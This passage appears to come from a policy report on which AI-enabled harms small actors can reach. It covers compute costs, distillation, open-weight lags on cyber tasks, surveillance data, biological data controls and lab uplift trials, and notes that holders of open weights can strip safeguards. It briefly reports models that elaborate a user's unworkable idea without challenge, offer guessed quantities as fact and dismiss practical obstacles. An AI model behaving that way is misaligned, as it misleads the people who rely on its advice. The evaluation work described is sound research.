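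Scher's question is the right one for nonproliferation, because an actor who is waiting needs only to catch up. But he measured capability by benchmark scores, and developers can train a small model to do well on familiar tests without making it as useful as a large one. One reader of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* accepted that the cost of reaching a given score had dropped 16-fold to 26-fold a year, but thought this overstated algorithmic progress. A planner has reason to assume that the compute needed falls about 3-fold a year in a slow case and 20-fold in a fast one, and to treat 60-fold as possible.

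The choice affects any rule that names a fixed amount of training compute. The European Union's AI Act treats models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as a possible systemic risk. If g is 3, a developer can match such a model with a tenth of the compute after about two years. If g is 60, the wait is under seven months. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes the alarming possibility that, if g is high, novices would have enough compute to train models that can help them make biological weapons soon after frontier models first gained that ability.

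### Distillation

A developer can shorten the wait by learning from a rival's finished model. In distillation, the developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Companies often use this technique to make small, cheap versions of their own models. Used on a competitor's model, it lets a follower skip some of the costly work of finding out what good training data looks like. Since about nine-tenths of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to work other than final training runs, a follower could save a great deal of compute.

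Denain and Wu looked for signs of this reduction in compute. A company that copies should need fewer experiments, so final runs should make up a larger share of its compute. That share was 22.6% at MiniMax, which Anthropic has accused of extracting over 13 million exchanges from its Claude models, and 9.6% at OpenAI. Z.AI's share was 12.3%, not much more than OpenAI's, and MiniMax's also drops to about 12% without its video models. Denain and Wu conclude that three companies are too few to settle the matter.

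Distillation does not remove the need for compute, since MiniMax still spent $141 million in a year. It mostly helps companies and states that can already train large models. Individuals and small groups benefit when one of those companies publishes its model's weights.

### Counting the wrong bill

That last route makes the waiting-time calculation irrelevant to many actors. If a capability cost $500 million to develop but the weights are public, an actor needs only to download and run them, so the high development cost doesn't mean that only a giant company or a state can have the capability. The relevant wait is the time until a good enough open-weight model appears.

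AISI measured that wait for cyber skills in July 2026. It gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, 18 of which a technically trained non-specialist could usually solve and eight of which usually require more than ten years' experience. It also ran each model ten times on a simulated 32-step attack that it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI then matched each open-weight model with the earlier closed model that performed about as well and counted the months between their releases. Z.AI's GLM-5.2 was four months behind on the short tasks and almost seven on the simulated attack, and DeepSeek V4 Pro was five months behind on the short tasks. Among open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months.

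The open models were also cheaper to run. On tasks that both models solved every time, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28, a 45-fold difference. GLM-5.2 saved less, at $6.12 against $15.17 for Claude Opus 4.6. The 45-fold difference applies only to work that DeepSeek V4 Pro can do reliably. On the simulated network, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not the strongest model even when new.

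AISI lists several limits besides the lack of defenders in its simulated networks. A model that stopped partway may have lacked the skill for that step or the ability to sustain a long plan. AISI did little to draw out the open models' best performance, so it may have underestimated them slightly. It used the developers' list prices but ran the open models through other providers. The results cover only cyber skills. Two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made unusually large advances in April 2026. No open-weight model had matched them at the time of the comparison, and AISI does not claim that open models will do so as quickly.

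Anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards the developer trained into the model. So a hosted model and an open-weight model with the same score pose different risks, even if they cost the same to run.

Training cost is still the right measure when an actor needs a capability that no developer has released, or a lead over rivals who can all download the same model. It also applies when a state refuses to depend on a foreign model for its weapons or intelligence work. An actor who needs millions of copies has to pay to run them, whoever trained the model.

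### Influence operations and fraud

Training cost is most misleading as a measure for influence operations and fraud, because these harms need so little compute. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026), by a researcher at the American policy institute RAND, measures how much they need, looking only at models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, which can run on good consumer hardware. Using scores for over 5,000 open models, Puri found that the model size needed for a given score had fallen about tenfold in a year.

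Puri then estimated the compute a model would need to produce the content of documented campaigns. In one, a network of 13,000 automated accounts posted about 65,000 messages on Twitter in the two weeks around the Brexit referendum. In another, a 2015 fraud against Ubiquiti, an American maker of network equipment, criminals posed as employees to request transfers and stole more than $46 million. He also estimated the compute for telephone fraud with cloned voices and for extortion with fabricated sexual images.

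He ran many simulations with different message lengths, model sizes and timescales, then widened the ranges tenfold in each direction to allow for factors he might have left out. Most of each range still fell within the capacity of a single older data-centre chip or a high-end Apple desktop computer, neither of which is subject to export controls. Ten of the older chips, which cost thousands of dollars second-hand, provided more compute than the upper estimate for every campaign.

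Puri asked whether governments could lower the limits on compute until they caught such campaigns. He estimated the compute for five ordinary uses, including predicting the shapes of 559 proteins, transcribing a day's calls at a call centre and training a system that recommends products. He reports that each needs more than any of the campaigns, which is probably too strong. His assumptions for the Twitter campaign, at two operations per parameter for each token a model writes, imply 10,000 to 600,000 trillion operations. His table gives less than that for the call centre, about the same for the protein work, and more for the recommendation system. The overlap is enough to support his main conclusion, because an inspector who saw only the amount of compute could not tell propaganda from protein research.

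Experiments that Puri reviews suggest that small models can write convincing messages for these campaigns. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found that open models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group and as persuasive as many larger models. Heiding and colleagues (2024) found that Claude 3.5 wrote deceptive emails as effective as those of human experts, and Puri points out that several open models of about 32 billion parameters have since overtaken it in general rankings. In work that Barnett cites, Costello and colleagues (2026) found that language models can also persuade people to believe conspiracy theories. AI-generated images have also become harder to identify. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, American adults could identify images from early versions of the image generator Midjourney about 71% of the time, but only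 54% for models released since 2025, which is little better than guessing.

Hackenburg's result matters most for deciding whether persuasion needs state-scale resources. If a much larger model is hardly more persuasive with a single message, that kind of persuasion behaves like a threshold capability, and small models have already passed the threshold. Conversations that last for weeks may be different, since a stronger model could remember more and adapt better. The participants in these experiments had also agreed to read the messages, whereas an influence operation has to find readers on platforms that are trying to remove its accounts. Nobody has shown that the 65,000 posts changed the result of the British vote, and Puri says only that people think they influenced it.

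Fraud depends less on reaching a large public, since one payment can be enough. The FBI recorded $2.9 billion in losses from business email fraud in 2023. Some of the growth in these losses may be due to AI, but nobody knows how much, and the Ubiquiti case came years before chatbots. Small groups could already commit such fraud, and AI mainly lets them reach more people.

Puri argues that campaigns can do harm even if limits on compute keep them small, though he accepts that limits would help against mass surveillance and drone swarms, where scale determines the harm. His alternatives also have weaknesses. A fraudulent sales call will be hard to catch with a filter for dangerous text, because its script resembles an honest one. Watermarks, hidden signals that mark a text or recording as artificial, help only when whoever runs the model leaves them in.

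The scarcer inputs to the email fraud are outside the model. Puri's simulation assumes that the criminals already control accounts inside the company, and they also need bank accounts to receive the money. Controls on those steps work equally well whether a person or a model wrote the email. A company can stop the fraud by requiring staff to ring a known number before making any large transfer.

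## Check for data that only governments or large platforms hold

The third check is whether the capability needs records that the actor cannot get. An actor may have a good enough model and the compute to run it but lack the data to use it on. For example, using a face recognition model to follow a dissident across a city also requires cameras on the streets she uses and a record that links her face to her name.

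Data becomes a barrier when its holder keeps it secret, when it is expensive to produce, or when it stays useful only if someone keeps collecting it.

### Mass surveillance

Mass surveillance means watching most of a population, including people nobody suspects of anything. The AI model is only one input, and a government holds most of the others or can demand them.

| Input | Who holds it | What a private actor can get |
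|---|---|---|
| Register linking names, faces and identity numbers | Interior ministries, passport offices | Leaked copies, which age |
| Camera network | Police, city authorities, shops | Footage from its own cameras |
| Phone and internet records | Telecom companies, large platforms | Location data that brokers buy from apps |
| Payment records | Banks, card companies | Spending profiles that brokers sell |
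| Legal power to demand these records and act on them | The state | Nothing |

Police in China's Xinjiang region use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combines data from cameras, phone scanners and informants into a risk score for each person, according to Global Issues' *The State Is Using Generative AI to Engineer Reality Through Informational Gaslighting* (2026). Police can detain people for patterns of behaviour without suspecting a specific crime. In one week of June 2017, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious, according to internal Chinese documents that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019. Officials sent 15,683 of them to internment camps and placed 706 in criminal detention. This happened five years before ChatGPT appeared, and it depended on checkpoints, informants and camps that no model could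 have supplied.

AI mainly reduces the work of going through the records. On 16 November 2026 Hong Kong's police switched on AI functions in their camera network to monitor crowds, read licence plates and track suspects (CNA, *Hong Kong rolls out AI facial recognition across CCTV network*, 2026). The police aim to have 60,000 cameras by 2028 and plan to link in cameras from shopping malls, according to the surveillance news digest Crow's Nest (*Hong Kong Police will add AI facial…*, 2026). Those 60,000 cameras would record 1.44 million hours of footage a day, and watching it all live would take 20,000 officers a day if each could watch nine screens for an eight-hour shift. The police told the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, that the software helps officers sift footage and that people review whatever it flags (Zhao, *Hong Kong's AI-powered surveillance camera network also safeguards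 national security*, 2026).

Messages, too, are easier to read at scale than to obtain. If ten million people each send 50 messages a day, of 20 tokens each, they produce ten billion tokens a day. At 250 words a minute, reading them all would occupy about 62,500 people full time. AISI's more expensive test runs cost $85 per 100 million tokens, and at that price a model could read the messages for $8,500 a day. Those runs probably benefited from discounts on text the model had already processed, so new messages could cost several times more, but even ten times the price comes to about $31 million a year. A medium-sized company could pay that, but it could not force telephone companies and messaging services to hand over the messages. Even a government may be unable to obtain them where a service uses end-to-end encryption.

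China is now adding language models to a surveillance system that already had the data. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, examines this expansion. Yeung's CNN article, *China’s censorship and surveillance were already intense. AI is turbocharging those systems*, describes tools that predict public demonstrations and monitor the moods of prison inmates. *Chinese Surveillance and AI* (Schneier on Security, 2025) quotes a summary that calls China the largest exporter of AI surveillance technology. An exporter can supply the cameras, software and engineers that small states often lack, while the buyer already has the identity register and the police. Export controls on surveillance equipment could therefore slow a small state, but only if China, the main exporter, took part, and it has little reason to.

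Democratic governments can also buy data they lack the legal power to demand. Epstein (2026), in *AI-Powered Surveillance Is Turning the United States into a Digital Police State*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union of Massachusetts, which campaigns against these practices, describes how Palantir and Babel Street pool Americans' personal data, including precise locations, for federal agencies. Ball (2026), in *We’re sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, uses an imagined crackdown on protesters to explain why such purchases matter, since logging in to a delivery service once with a social media account can be enough to link an anonymous account to a real name. Bondank (2026), in *The Law Can't Keep Up with Flock's AI Surveillance*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that Flock, which sells licence-plate readers to American police, has built a system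 that can track dissenters and that the law has not caught up. Local governments can still limit this, and Crow's Nest notes that at least ten moved to curb or drop Flock's cameras in the second half of 2026.

Some states also depend on a company to store the data they collect. Israel's signals intelligence unit, Unit 8200, kept an enormous store of intercepted calls in a Microsoft data centre in the Netherlands. After the Guardian and two partner outlets exposed the arrangement in 2025, Microsoft cut off the unit's access to some cloud storage and AI services, according to the Guardian's report, which the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reproduces. A cloud company can therefore limit what a state does with its data, unless the state uses its own data centres.

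### What bought data lets a private actor do

Data brokers collect personal records from apps, shops and public registers and sell them. Researchers at Duke University bought records on named American service members, including health and financial details, for as little as 12 cents each (*Data Brokers and the Sale of Data on U.S. Military Personnel*, 2023).

Private groups can use commercially available app data to seriously harm someone without any state's help. In 2021 The Pillar, a Catholic newsletter, used such data to link one phone to a senior official of the US bishops' conference and reported that he had used a gay dating app. He resigned. Two years later the Washington Post reported that a Catholic group in Colorado had spent at least $4 million on similar data to identify priests who used such apps. A private group with a few million dollars could therefore search a whole profession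 for one kind of behaviour.

Neither case needed advanced AI. A model makes it easier to match scattered records to a name, so a stalker or blackmailer could probably pursue more people. But a broker has data only on people whose apps send it data, and the buyer cannot arrest anyone. Controlling a population therefore still takes a state, though a small actor can expose or harass a few people.

Restricting data brokers is the natural control here. Since 2024, US law has barred brokers from selling Americans' sensitive data to buyers controlled by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Domestic buyers can still buy the same records in much of the country.

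### Biological data

In biology the barrier is the cost of producing the data. Models have to learn from laboratory measurements because the rules of most biology are not fully known, as the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) explains. A chess program, by contrast, can use the rules of chess to generate its own practice games. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, needed about 150,000 known structures before it could predict hundreds of millions, according to *Deterrence by Resilience* (2026) from Harvard's Belfer Center.

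Those structures were public, but a small number of laboratories hold most data on pathogens, and their access rules are inconsistent. Governments can also restrict the instruments that produce data, which are harder to copy than the data files. In January 2025, the US government placed export controls on certain high-end laboratory instruments, partly to limit the datasets that rival countries could generate with them.

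Researchers have since proposed controlling the most sensitive files directly. More than 100 scientists endorsed data controls after a 2025 meeting at Asilomar in California. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels. The vast majority of biological data would be at level 0, with no restrictions. Higher levels would add, in turn, monitored access, identity checks, approval of each use, and screening in advance. At the top levels, researchers would send their programs to a secure computer that holds the data, and staff would check the results before releasing them. An independent board would write the rules, which would apply to both privately and government-funded scientists. Researchers would get decisions by a fixed deadline and could appeal them.

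The proposal covers only new data. Yassif, of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation that supports controlled access, thinks withdrawing data that is already public would probably be futile and could harm research and public health. She says most of the data for future biology models does not exist yet, so it could still be controlled. Until someone sets rules, developers decide for themselves what to leave out. Jassi Pannu, one of Bloomfield's co-authors, says that without expert guidance some developers "make their best guess" (Euronews (2026)).

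The National Academies raise the more basic objection that nobody can tell in advance which data points give a model a dangerous ability, so a developer would have to exclude large amounts of data and lose useful abilities too. They recommend making more high-quality biological data public. Later evidence weakens part of this objection. AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) reports that leaving out selected data can be effective and selective, but that further training may undo the effect. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that their levels will need revision if models can learn the same abilities from large amounts of ordinary data. The case for the scheme assumes that dangerous abilities depend on a narrow set of data, and the evidence for that is still early.

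Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions during an outbreak, but *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?*, a 2026 post from the University of Virginia, points out that scientists shared the first genome on 10 January 2020 and companies were choosing vaccine candidates before anyone knew how large the outbreak would be. An expert panel would have had to grant the exception before it could see the need. An automatic exception, triggered by the first reports of an unknown disease, might meet this objection, but it would also open the data just when somebody might want to misuse it.

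US policy on data access is mixed. In June 2026, members of both parties introduced a bill to give US researchers easier access to biological data, according to *Congress Takes Steps to Make Biological Data a Strategic National Resource* (2026) by the NSCEB, a congressional commission on biotechnology. Even with the data and a trained model, making a design work in a laboratory still takes hands-on skill.

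### Battlefield data

Military data is scarce because few countries are fighting the kind of war that produces it. Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, says in Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day* that his country holds millions of annotated frames from tens of thousands of combat flights. Annotated frames are images with each object labelled, and armies use them to train software that recognises targets, including the software in drones.

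Ukraine has widened access to its battlefield data in stages. Palantir has worked with the data since 2022. In January 2026 the government opened the Brave1 Dataroom, a secure platform on Palantir's software, to Ukrainian developers with security clearance (Digital State; CEPA). Firms use its visual and thermal images of aerial targets to build interceptor drones (Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*). In March Fedorov extended access to allies (Reuters, *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies’ AI models*, 2026). Steckler and Winter-Levy see this as a way for a country without leading AI companies to gain leverage over countries that have them (*Ukraine’s AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand*, 2026).

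Partners send their training code to the platform, which trains the model without giving them the footage. Developers "cannot copy or extract the data itself", a ministry official told UNITED24 Media. Bloomfield and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for pathogen data but would also stop the most hazardous trained models from leaving. Ukraine's partners presumably take their models home, since they want them for their own weapons. Ukraine therefore keeps its data exclusive but shares the capability with governments and companies it chooses, and has to trust them with it.

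### How exclusive data escapes

Data that only a state can collect may not stay with that state. In mid-2022 an anonymous seller on a hacking forum offered more than 23 terabytes of records, supposedly from the Shanghai police and covering a billion people, for ten bitcoin, then about $200,000. The Wall Street Journal and other outlets called people listed in a free sample, and several confirmed their details. Security researchers found that a page for managing the database had been accessible online without a password for more than a year. The Shanghai authorities did not publicly confirm the leak, so the total of a billion is the seller's figure. Even so, the seller was offering records that took a state years to compile at a price a small group could pay.

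Insiders also sell records a few at a time. In 2020 the investigative group Bellingcat used phone and travel records from Russia's black market to identify officers of the Federal Security Service who had followed the opposition leader Alexei Navalny before he was poisoned. Bellingcat wrote that a few hundred euros could buy such records. Crow's Nest mentions three officers in the United States who faced charges over alleged misuse of automated licence-plate readers.

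A leaked copy is less useful than continuing access, and the difference depends on what the data describes. Names, birth dates and identity numbers last a lifetime, so a stolen register stays useful for fraud and for tracing people. Footage from a war loses value as equipment and tactics change, and CEPA says the innovation cycle at the front takes months or sometimes weeks. Somebody who bought the Shanghai records would know where people lived in 2022 but could not follow them through the city today without access to its cameras.

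An analyst should ask separately who holds the stored records and who controls the continuing collection. Access controls on the original records don't protect copies that have already leaked. Short retention periods limit how much can leak. Hong Kong's police, for example, say they will delete personal data from the camera network within six months, so a thief would get at most six months of records of people's movements.

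## Check for hands-on skill: biological weapons

The fourth check is whether the actor has the practical skill to do the work, and biological weapons are the main case. Much of the science is in journals and much of the equipment is ordinary, but an experiment that works for its author often fails for someone trying it for the first time. A language model can explain a method to anyone who asks. Since 2025, researchers have run trials to measure how much those explanations help people do the work, and AI companies base their safeguards partly on the results.

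### Know-how that nobody writes down

The standard account of tacit knowledge in weapons design is a 1995 article by the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*. They define explicit knowledge as knowledge that can be put fully into words or symbols, so that anyone can copy it and send it to a stranger. Tacit knowledge has not been put into words, and perhaps cannot be. The American weapons designers they interviewed said their judgement took years to acquire, through working beside older colleagues and seeing designs tested. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if a generation stopped designing weapons, its successors would have to reinvent much of this skill. The Nth Country Experiment supports them only partly, because its physicists produced a design from library books, though they never had to build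 it.

Kathleen Vogel applied the idea to biology in *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013). In 2002 scientists in New York State announced that they had made a virus from its published genetic sequence, and many commentators concluded that anyone with the sequence could now do the same. Vogel found that the work depended on a preparation that even experienced laboratories struggled to make correctly, and that people learned how to make it from someone who already could.

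In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley shifted attention from the individual to the organisation. She argued that a weapons programme needs many kinds of specialist, each with part of the know-how, and succeeds only if managers let them work together over a long period.

Some biosecurity researchers think the word "tacit" now covers too much. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026), written for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, ranks laboratory skills by how long they take to learn. Measuring liquids and keeping samples sterile take days with a supervisor or weeks without one. Running a whole procedure without missing a step takes weeks to months, and diagnosing a failure that no manual covers takes years. In their view the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills, so a lack of laboratory experience is a weak defence.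 They cite the 7,500 students a year who enter an international competition to engineer organisms. Those students have teachers and supportive universities, however, so their success is weaker evidence of what someone could do alone and in secret.

### The Soviet programme and Aum Shinrikyo

The Soviet Union ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. It expanded the programme in the early 1970s, as it was joining the treaty that banned such weapons, and hid much of the work inside Biopreparat, a nominally civilian agency. Tens of thousands of people worked on the programme until the early 1990s. In 1979 an accidental release from a military site in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people, which shows that the programme could make a lethal agent in quantity.

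Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks the Soviet biological weapons program produced little for what it cost. Secrecy kept scientists at one institute from learning what those at another had found. When the government wanted a new plant in Kazakhstan to make a weapon that an older site already made, the written procedures were not enough. Specialists from the older site had to move there and spend years getting production to work. The Soviet state could do this because it could transfer staff by order and wait for results.

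Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect, failed to carry out an effective biological attack even though it had thousands of followers, its own buildings, university-trained scientists and assets that most estimates put in the hundreds of millions of dollars. From 1990 it tried several times to release biological agents in and around Tokyo, but nobody is known to have been hurt. The sect then turned to chemical weapons, and in March 1995 its members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands.

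Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, and six colleagues interviewed imprisoned members of the sect for *Aum Shinrikyo: Insights Into How Terrorists Develop Biological and Chemical Weapons* (2011). They trace the failure largely to people and management. The man in charge of the biological work had been a graduate student in virology, but his background did not match his tasks. The chemist who ran the chemical programme was much better suited to his. The sect's strict hierarchy made it easy to start lethal projects in secret, because nobody questioned the leader, but it also meant that nobody assessed the results honestly. Accidents happened repeatedly, and the time spent learning by trial and error made it more likely that the police would step in.

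Danzig and colleagues still warned that a group that keeps trying may eventually succeed, and they compared the public's position to a game of Russian roulette. This is also only one case, from before most people had the internet. But it is the best evidence on whether money and degrees are enough for a small actor, and in this case they were not.

A model might have corrected some of the sect's technical mistakes. It would probably have helped less with leaders who did not want bad news. Current models have a similar fault. In tests Anthropic published in April 2026, expert graders found cases where its model Claude Mythos Preview elaborated a user's unworkable idea without challenging it.

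### Novices in a laboratory

Uplift is the difference between how well people do a task with AI and how well they do it with ordinary resources such as the internet. The cleanest way to measure it is to randomly divide people into two groups and give only one group the AI.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial in a physical laboratory. Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. One group could use the internet but not AI tools. The other could use both the internet and the leading large language models (LLMs) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

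The participants attended 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, about a month of full-time work. They had a fully equipped laboratory, a set of goals and a stock list that included materials they did not need. Their only training was in safety rules, along with some practice with AI tools. The five tasks together modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus in place of a dangerous one. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

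Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This difference is well within the range of chance.

The result surprised almost everyone who had made a prediction. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 30 people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the outcome.

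| Share completing the core tasks | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed by the trial's planners | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Predicted by the forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Observed | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecasts implied that about 21 people in the AI group would finish. The forecasters overestimated the novices as well as the models, since the internet group also did about half as well as predicted.

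The AI group did better on smaller measures in the same trial. More of them succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), and the difference was statistically significant among people who attended nearly every session. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues broke the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Combining all five tasks in one statistical model, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range was 0.74 to 2.62, where a value below 1 would mean that AI made success less likely.

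That range matters more than the headline result because so few people finished that the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial can rule out a very large effect from the models of mid-2025, but it cannot show that they had no effect.

In an earlier pilot, Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American weapons laboratory, asked ten employees with no bench experience to make bacteria produce a human protein. It randomly assigned some to use OpenAI's o1 and the others to use only the internet. The group with AI seemed to do slightly better, but ten people are too few to tell.

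### Why high test scores did not carry over to the bench

The forecasters had good reason to expect more, because models were already outscoring virologists on written questions. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial, writes in an essay for METR that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 58% on a newer version of that test, compared with an average of 22% for experts.

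Models also help novices do much better at biology tasks done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on eight sets of these tasks. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on most of the tests that had expert scores. They still did worse than the models alone, so they didn't make full use of the models' ability.

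The main reason to be careful with benchmarks is that a fourfold gain on paper came with no clear gain in the laboratory. Hong and colleagues suggest that the results differ because experts write the test questions in technical language that leads to the right answer, while a beginner may not know what to ask or may not notice a wrong reply. Some of the skill is also hard to put into text. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more useful than any single model, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work to the model. The people who used the models most did not do better at growing cells.

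A score of 58% on a virology test measures the quality of a model's advice, so an analyst who reads it as "better than a virologist" is inferring laboratory skill that the test did not measure. The score is still informative, because a model that gave bad advice could not help anyone. It shows that getting good advice is a smaller obstacle, but not how much difficulty remains in the laboratory work.

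### Why a null result from 2025 may not last

Treating the trial as a permanent finding about biology would be the opposite mistake. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a joint analysis by SecureBio and RAND, reviews the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks and looks at the DNA assembly task. That task begins with a choice of materials and method, which people can make on a computer without bench skill.

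According to the notebooks, only 29 people in the AI group started the bench work with a choice that could have succeeded, and 12 of them (41%) did succeed. The original analysis had counted 56 people as choosing correctly, which put the success rate at 21% and made hands-on skill seem to be the problem. But many of the 56 had ordered several materials, only some of which were right, and then used the wrong ones. Models had often given the wrong advice.

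The 41% probably makes the novices look somewhat more skilled than they were, as Rodriguez and colleagues partly acknowledge, because people who chose correctly may also have been more careful workers. Even so, part of what looked like missing hand skill was bad information, and models have improved fastest at supplying information. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. They think a repeat of the trial could find a larger effect, but nobody has published one yet.

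Growing cells turned out to be the easiest of the three core tasks, although it seemed to depend most on touch and visual judgment. Hong and colleagues had expected beginners to find it hard because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group managed it. This supports Jia and colleagues on the basic skills. However, few participants completed the whole sequence, which is evidence against the rest following quickly, at least within a month's work.

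A real project would be harder than the trial in some ways and easier in others. Hong and colleagues left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, simplified some tasks and did not ask anyone to join the steps into one continuous project. But a determined group could spend years on the work and talk to one another, and would have newer models. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running.

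Righetti wants trials like this run about twice a year to check what the benchmarks seem to show. This one cost $1.9 million, less than one of the leading biology benchmarks, and he thinks the field is short of people who can run trials rather than money. Although the trial had a null result, it measured how often unaided novices succeed, which analysts had previously had to guess.

### Trained biologists

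Trained people start higher on Musheno's ladder, so they may need less help to pass the gate. But the published trials with trained people have tested written plans. As of spring 2026, no public trial had measured how much AI helps trained biologists with lab work.

*Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure* (Esvelt, 2025; CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) describes an early trial in which biologists with graduate training tried to work out a newly recognised biological danger before a report on it was published. Some used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and others used web search, and the two groups did about equally well. Because the report was still secret, the trial tested whether a model could help people find a new threat rather than retrieve a known one.

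Anthropic runs the most detailed public tests. In one, biologists with doctorates but no weapons or defence background had 16 hours to write a complete laboratory plan for a demanding task on a known virus, for which the method is already published. Graders counted how many of 18 possible critical errors each plan contained, any one of which would make the whole plan fail. The 12 people using Claude Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical errors, and the 10 using the older Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. The plans written with Mythos Preview were also significantly better than those of six people who had only the internet, but no plan was complete. Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 notable. It adds that a large gap would remain between writing even a perfect plan and carrying it out.

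Groups this small give noisy results. In an earlier round, people using Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 errors, fewer than people using its successor. Anthropic thinks the Opus 4.5 group's extra day may explain some of the difference.

More recent exercises compare generalists with specialists. According to the biodefence newsletter *Five Things* (2026), general biologists working with Claude Mythos 5 scored as well as specialists in the relevant field. In September 2026, Anthropic described a defensive exercise with the model's successor, Claude Mythos 5.1, in which PhD biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI, had to protect a crop against an engineered disease. Two of the five teams included plant disease specialists. Those teams scored slightly higher overall, but graders could not reliably tell the specialists' work from the generalists', and the best generalist team beat one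 of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants said they could not have done the task without the model.

The specialists' one remaining advantage was spotting subtle errors. They noticed that two parts of a design conflicted, which the model had missed. In the same tests, the model gave quantities that turned out to be guesses and dismissed practical obstacles until someone challenged it. People who knew how to challenge it caught these mistakes, and the others carried them forward. A model may therefore help a biologist moving into a neighbouring field more than a beginner, because the biologist can recognise a bad answer.

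*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the November results for Anthropic's newest model. Graders estimated that teams using it would have needed 15 working days to produce their reports without it. The equivalent estimate for teams using Claude Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. No report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The time saved is growing quickly, while the quality of judgement is improving slowly.

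### What the companies' ratings mean

AI companies use these results to rate models, and the ratings determine which safeguards each model gets. In April 2025 OpenAI warned that its models were approaching its "high" category for biological risk, and a month later Anthropic tightened its safeguards after a trial in which Claude Opus 4 improved people's performance 2.53-fold, according to *How to solve AI biosecurity*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum.

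Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers significant help with known weapons for people with a basic technical education. As a precaution, the company treats its strongest models as having reached it. CB-2 concerns new weapons, and the company has not rated any model at that level.

The definition of CB-2 has changed, however. In April 2026 the threshold was whether a model could "significantly help" a team, such as a moderately resourced one with expert support. Anthropic conceded then that many models already met a very literal reading of those words. In June, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 was below the threshold but called this "a much less clear judgment" than before. It also thought that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", which would have put Mythos 5 above the threshold under a literal reading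 of the April wording. By September the test was whether a model could stand in for one of a small number of world-leading specialists, which is harder to meet. An analyst comparing ratings from different months or companies has to compare the definitions first.

MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination* criticises Anthropic for relying on labour-intensive evaluations that involve few experts, and for having no third party check the conclusion. Mowshowitz agrees with the November rating but wants the company to state what score would have changed it.

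### Whether novices or experts matter more

*LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, responds to some readers who found the novice trial reassuring. It argues that novices are the wrong group to measure if the worry is an extreme catastrophe, because AI will make trained people dangerous first. If so, a study of novices would give a late warning.

The disagreement is easier to follow with some arithmetic. Suppose N people of one kind attempt something, each with a small chance p of success, and AI multiplies that chance by k. The expected number of extra successes is

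N × p × (k − 1)

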